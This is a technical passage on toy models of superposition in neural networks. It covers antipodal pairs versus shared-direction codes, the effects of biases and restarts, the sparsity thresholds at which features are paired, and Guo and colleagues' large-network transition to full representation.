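Some runs that start with opposite signs also end in the shared-direction code. Suppose w₁ is still shorter than 1 and w₂ is slightly negative. In collisions, the output for feature 1 is already too low, and the negative weight lowers it further. If w₂ is close enough to zero, this added error outweighs the benefit of representing feature 2, and gradient descent moves w₂ across zero. No run that starts shorter than √2 crosses in the other direction. If the two starting signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least half of such runs should therefore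 miss the antipodal pair, however sparse the data.

Training can also be slow when the data is very sparse. According to the second derivatives Gerraty calculated, the loss near the shared-direction code curves less when the weights turn than when they change length, by a factor of about 15 at S = 0.8 and about 270 at S = 0.99. In a run with same-sign weights, the weights would quickly reach a length of 1 and then hardly turn. The loss would be close to p/3, the loss from dropping a feature, at whatever angle they stopped.

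### Restarts and averages

Suppose that ten runs without biases at S = 0.8 split evenly between the two minima. Discarding the worst run leaves five antipodal pairs and four shared-direction codes. Across these nine runs, the second weight's length averages 0.88 and the overlap averages 0.79, which matches neither code. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss would show the antipodal pair correctly unless all ten starts led to the other minimum. If the signs are independent and each minimum is equally likely, the probability of that is about one in a thousand.

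Averaging would also hide the crossing at S ≈ 0.418, where the two minima have equal loss. Both minima exist on either side of the crossing, so runs would still end in both. The share of runs reaching each minimum might change with sparsity, but nothing makes it jump at the crossing. An experiment could detect the crossing by comparing the lowest loss found in each quadrant.

In some other experiments, Elhage and colleagues did select networks by lowest loss. For a model with ten features, five neurons and an additional ReLU in the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed only the best. They found more structure in these networks than in typical runs, including ranges of sparsity over which the best arrangement stayed the same.

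### How biases change the prediction

The prediction from starting signs does not apply directly to the networks in the published diagrams, because the shared-direction code is no longer a minimum when the biases are free.

But this does not create a downhill path to the antipodal pair. To get there from weights of the same sign, one weight must pass through zero. At that point the output for its feature is constant, so the loss is at least the variance of that feature, p/3 − p²/4, which is 0.0567 at S = 0.8. Some codes with weights of the same sign have a lower loss, such as W = [1.05, 0.39] with biases of −0.15 and 0.04, which has a loss of about 0.055. Gradient descent with very small steps never increases the loss, so a run that reaches this code can't get to the pair, which has a loss of 0.013.

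With biases, the loss has to rise by only about 0.002 from the example code to cross the barrier, compared with 0.010 without biases (from 0.0567 at the shared-direction code to 0.0667 at the axis). Larger steps or the noise from random batches could carry a run over the lower barrier. To return from the pair, the loss would have to rise from 0.013 to 0.057, so noise should mostly move runs towards the pair.

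This may be why the published diagram shows a clear region of pairs in sparse data, even though the starting signs alone would trap many runs elsewhere. The diagram contains only averages, so it cannot confirm this. This could be tested directly by recording the signs of the weights at the start and end of each run, for runs with and without biases.

### Pairs in larger networks

The two-feature calculation also helps explain the behavior of a network with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained it with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense data, the network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the data became sparser, antipodal pairs appeared, starting with the less important features and gradually reaching the most important.

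The fixed codes predict this order. With features numbered by importance, storing a sixth feature adds the least loss when it is paired with the fifth. The next step adds feature 7, and feature 4 no longer has a dimension to itself. At every step the comparison is the same as in the one-dimensional case, with I equal to the ratio of the two importances.

| Added feature | Feature that loses its own dimension | Ratio I | No biases: worthwhile below | Mean output for dropped features |
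|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.70 | p = 0.82 | p = 0.51 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.34 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.37 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.17 | p = 0.29 | p = 0.24 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.082 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.040 | p = 0.078 | p = 0.073 |

The most important feature should keep its own dimension until each feature is active on fewer than about 8% of inputs. These thresholds come from comparing only codes made of pairs and dedicated dimensions. On the sparsest data, the trained network put every feature in superposition, with positive interference and negative biases, and the thresholds no longer describe it.

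### The plateau at half a dimension per feature

Antipodal pairs are also common in a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of stored features by summing the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, since a stored feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one about 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

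As the data became sparser, the ratio of hidden dimensions to stored features stayed close to 1 over one range of sparsity and close to 1/2 over another, rather than falling steadily. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features, arranged in antipodal pairs. The pattern does not depend much on the size of the network. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubles the number of stored features, as long as there are many more features than dimensions.

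Sixty is also the largest number of features that 30 dimensions can hold without any positive overlap. The earlier calculation for adding a fifth feature to a square also applies to 30 perpendicular pairs. Therefore, when features are rare, a network at the plateau cannot lower its loss by gradually adding a 61st feature unless it also changes its biases or rearranges the other features.

Individual features in these networks form other shapes too, including the pentagons that Chen and colleagues studied in two dimensions. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, later reported that the shapes often become cleaner when more features compete for space, and that longer training also seems to help. Some of the irregularity in the published plots may therefore come from unfinished training.

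The share of a dimension that a feature occupies can also jump during training. In one run that ended with all the features in pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw features suddenly change their shares and swap places, and the loss dropped each time. McGrath suggested that such networks might be moving between minima like the two on the exact surface. But gradient descent cannot leave a minimum without noise or large steps. A network that passed slowly near a saddle point and then descended rapidly would show the same kind of drop.

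### Very large networks

Guo and colleagues trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width of the hidden layer. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they all had the same statistics. Features in the first group had vectors with lengths of order 1, while those in the second had vectors with lengths near zero. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature.

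They describe this as a continuous phase transition from partial to full representation, because the fraction of features represented rises to 1 without a jump. This is compatible with the abrupt changes in the small models. Below the transition, almost all features are still either stored or nearly absent. The proportion stored changes smoothly because each feature is only one of 10,000.

The loss from dropping a feature does not depend on the width, while the interference from storing it decreases as the layer gets wider. From this balance, Guo and colleagues estimate that full representation begins at a width of roughly

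m* ≈ E·log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. This is the form for active values spread uniformly from zero upwards. With n = 10,000 and E = 50 it gives about 265. The trained networks had reached full representation by a width of 350, so the estimate has the right size but is not exact. The theory applies strictly only when E and m are large and n is much larger still.

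The preference for negative interference is still present at this scale, but weaker. Guo and colleagues measured the interference in a variant where all feature vectors have the same length. In wider layers, its distribution was skewed, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian distribution of the same variance. Training had reduced the interference that passes through the ReLU. The skew disappears as the ratio of width to number of features falls, and the Gaussian approximation then works well.

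Random starts mattered much less than the two-feature surface would suggest. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the differences in the loss and in the fraction of features represented were too small to see in their plots. They used fresh data at every step and trained for 30,000 steps, and training for up to 50,000 did not change the results. With thousands of features, the effects of individual starting directions may largely average out. However, agreement between seeds does not prove that the networks found the lowest possible loss, since all the runs could have ended in similar local minima.

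The split into two groups also depends on how similar the features are in frequency. When Guo and colleagues made some features moderately more common than others, the network represented the common ones first and the transition remained. When the frequencies fell as the inverse square of a feature's rank, the lengths varied continuously from the most common feature to the rarest, with no clear division between stored and dropped features.
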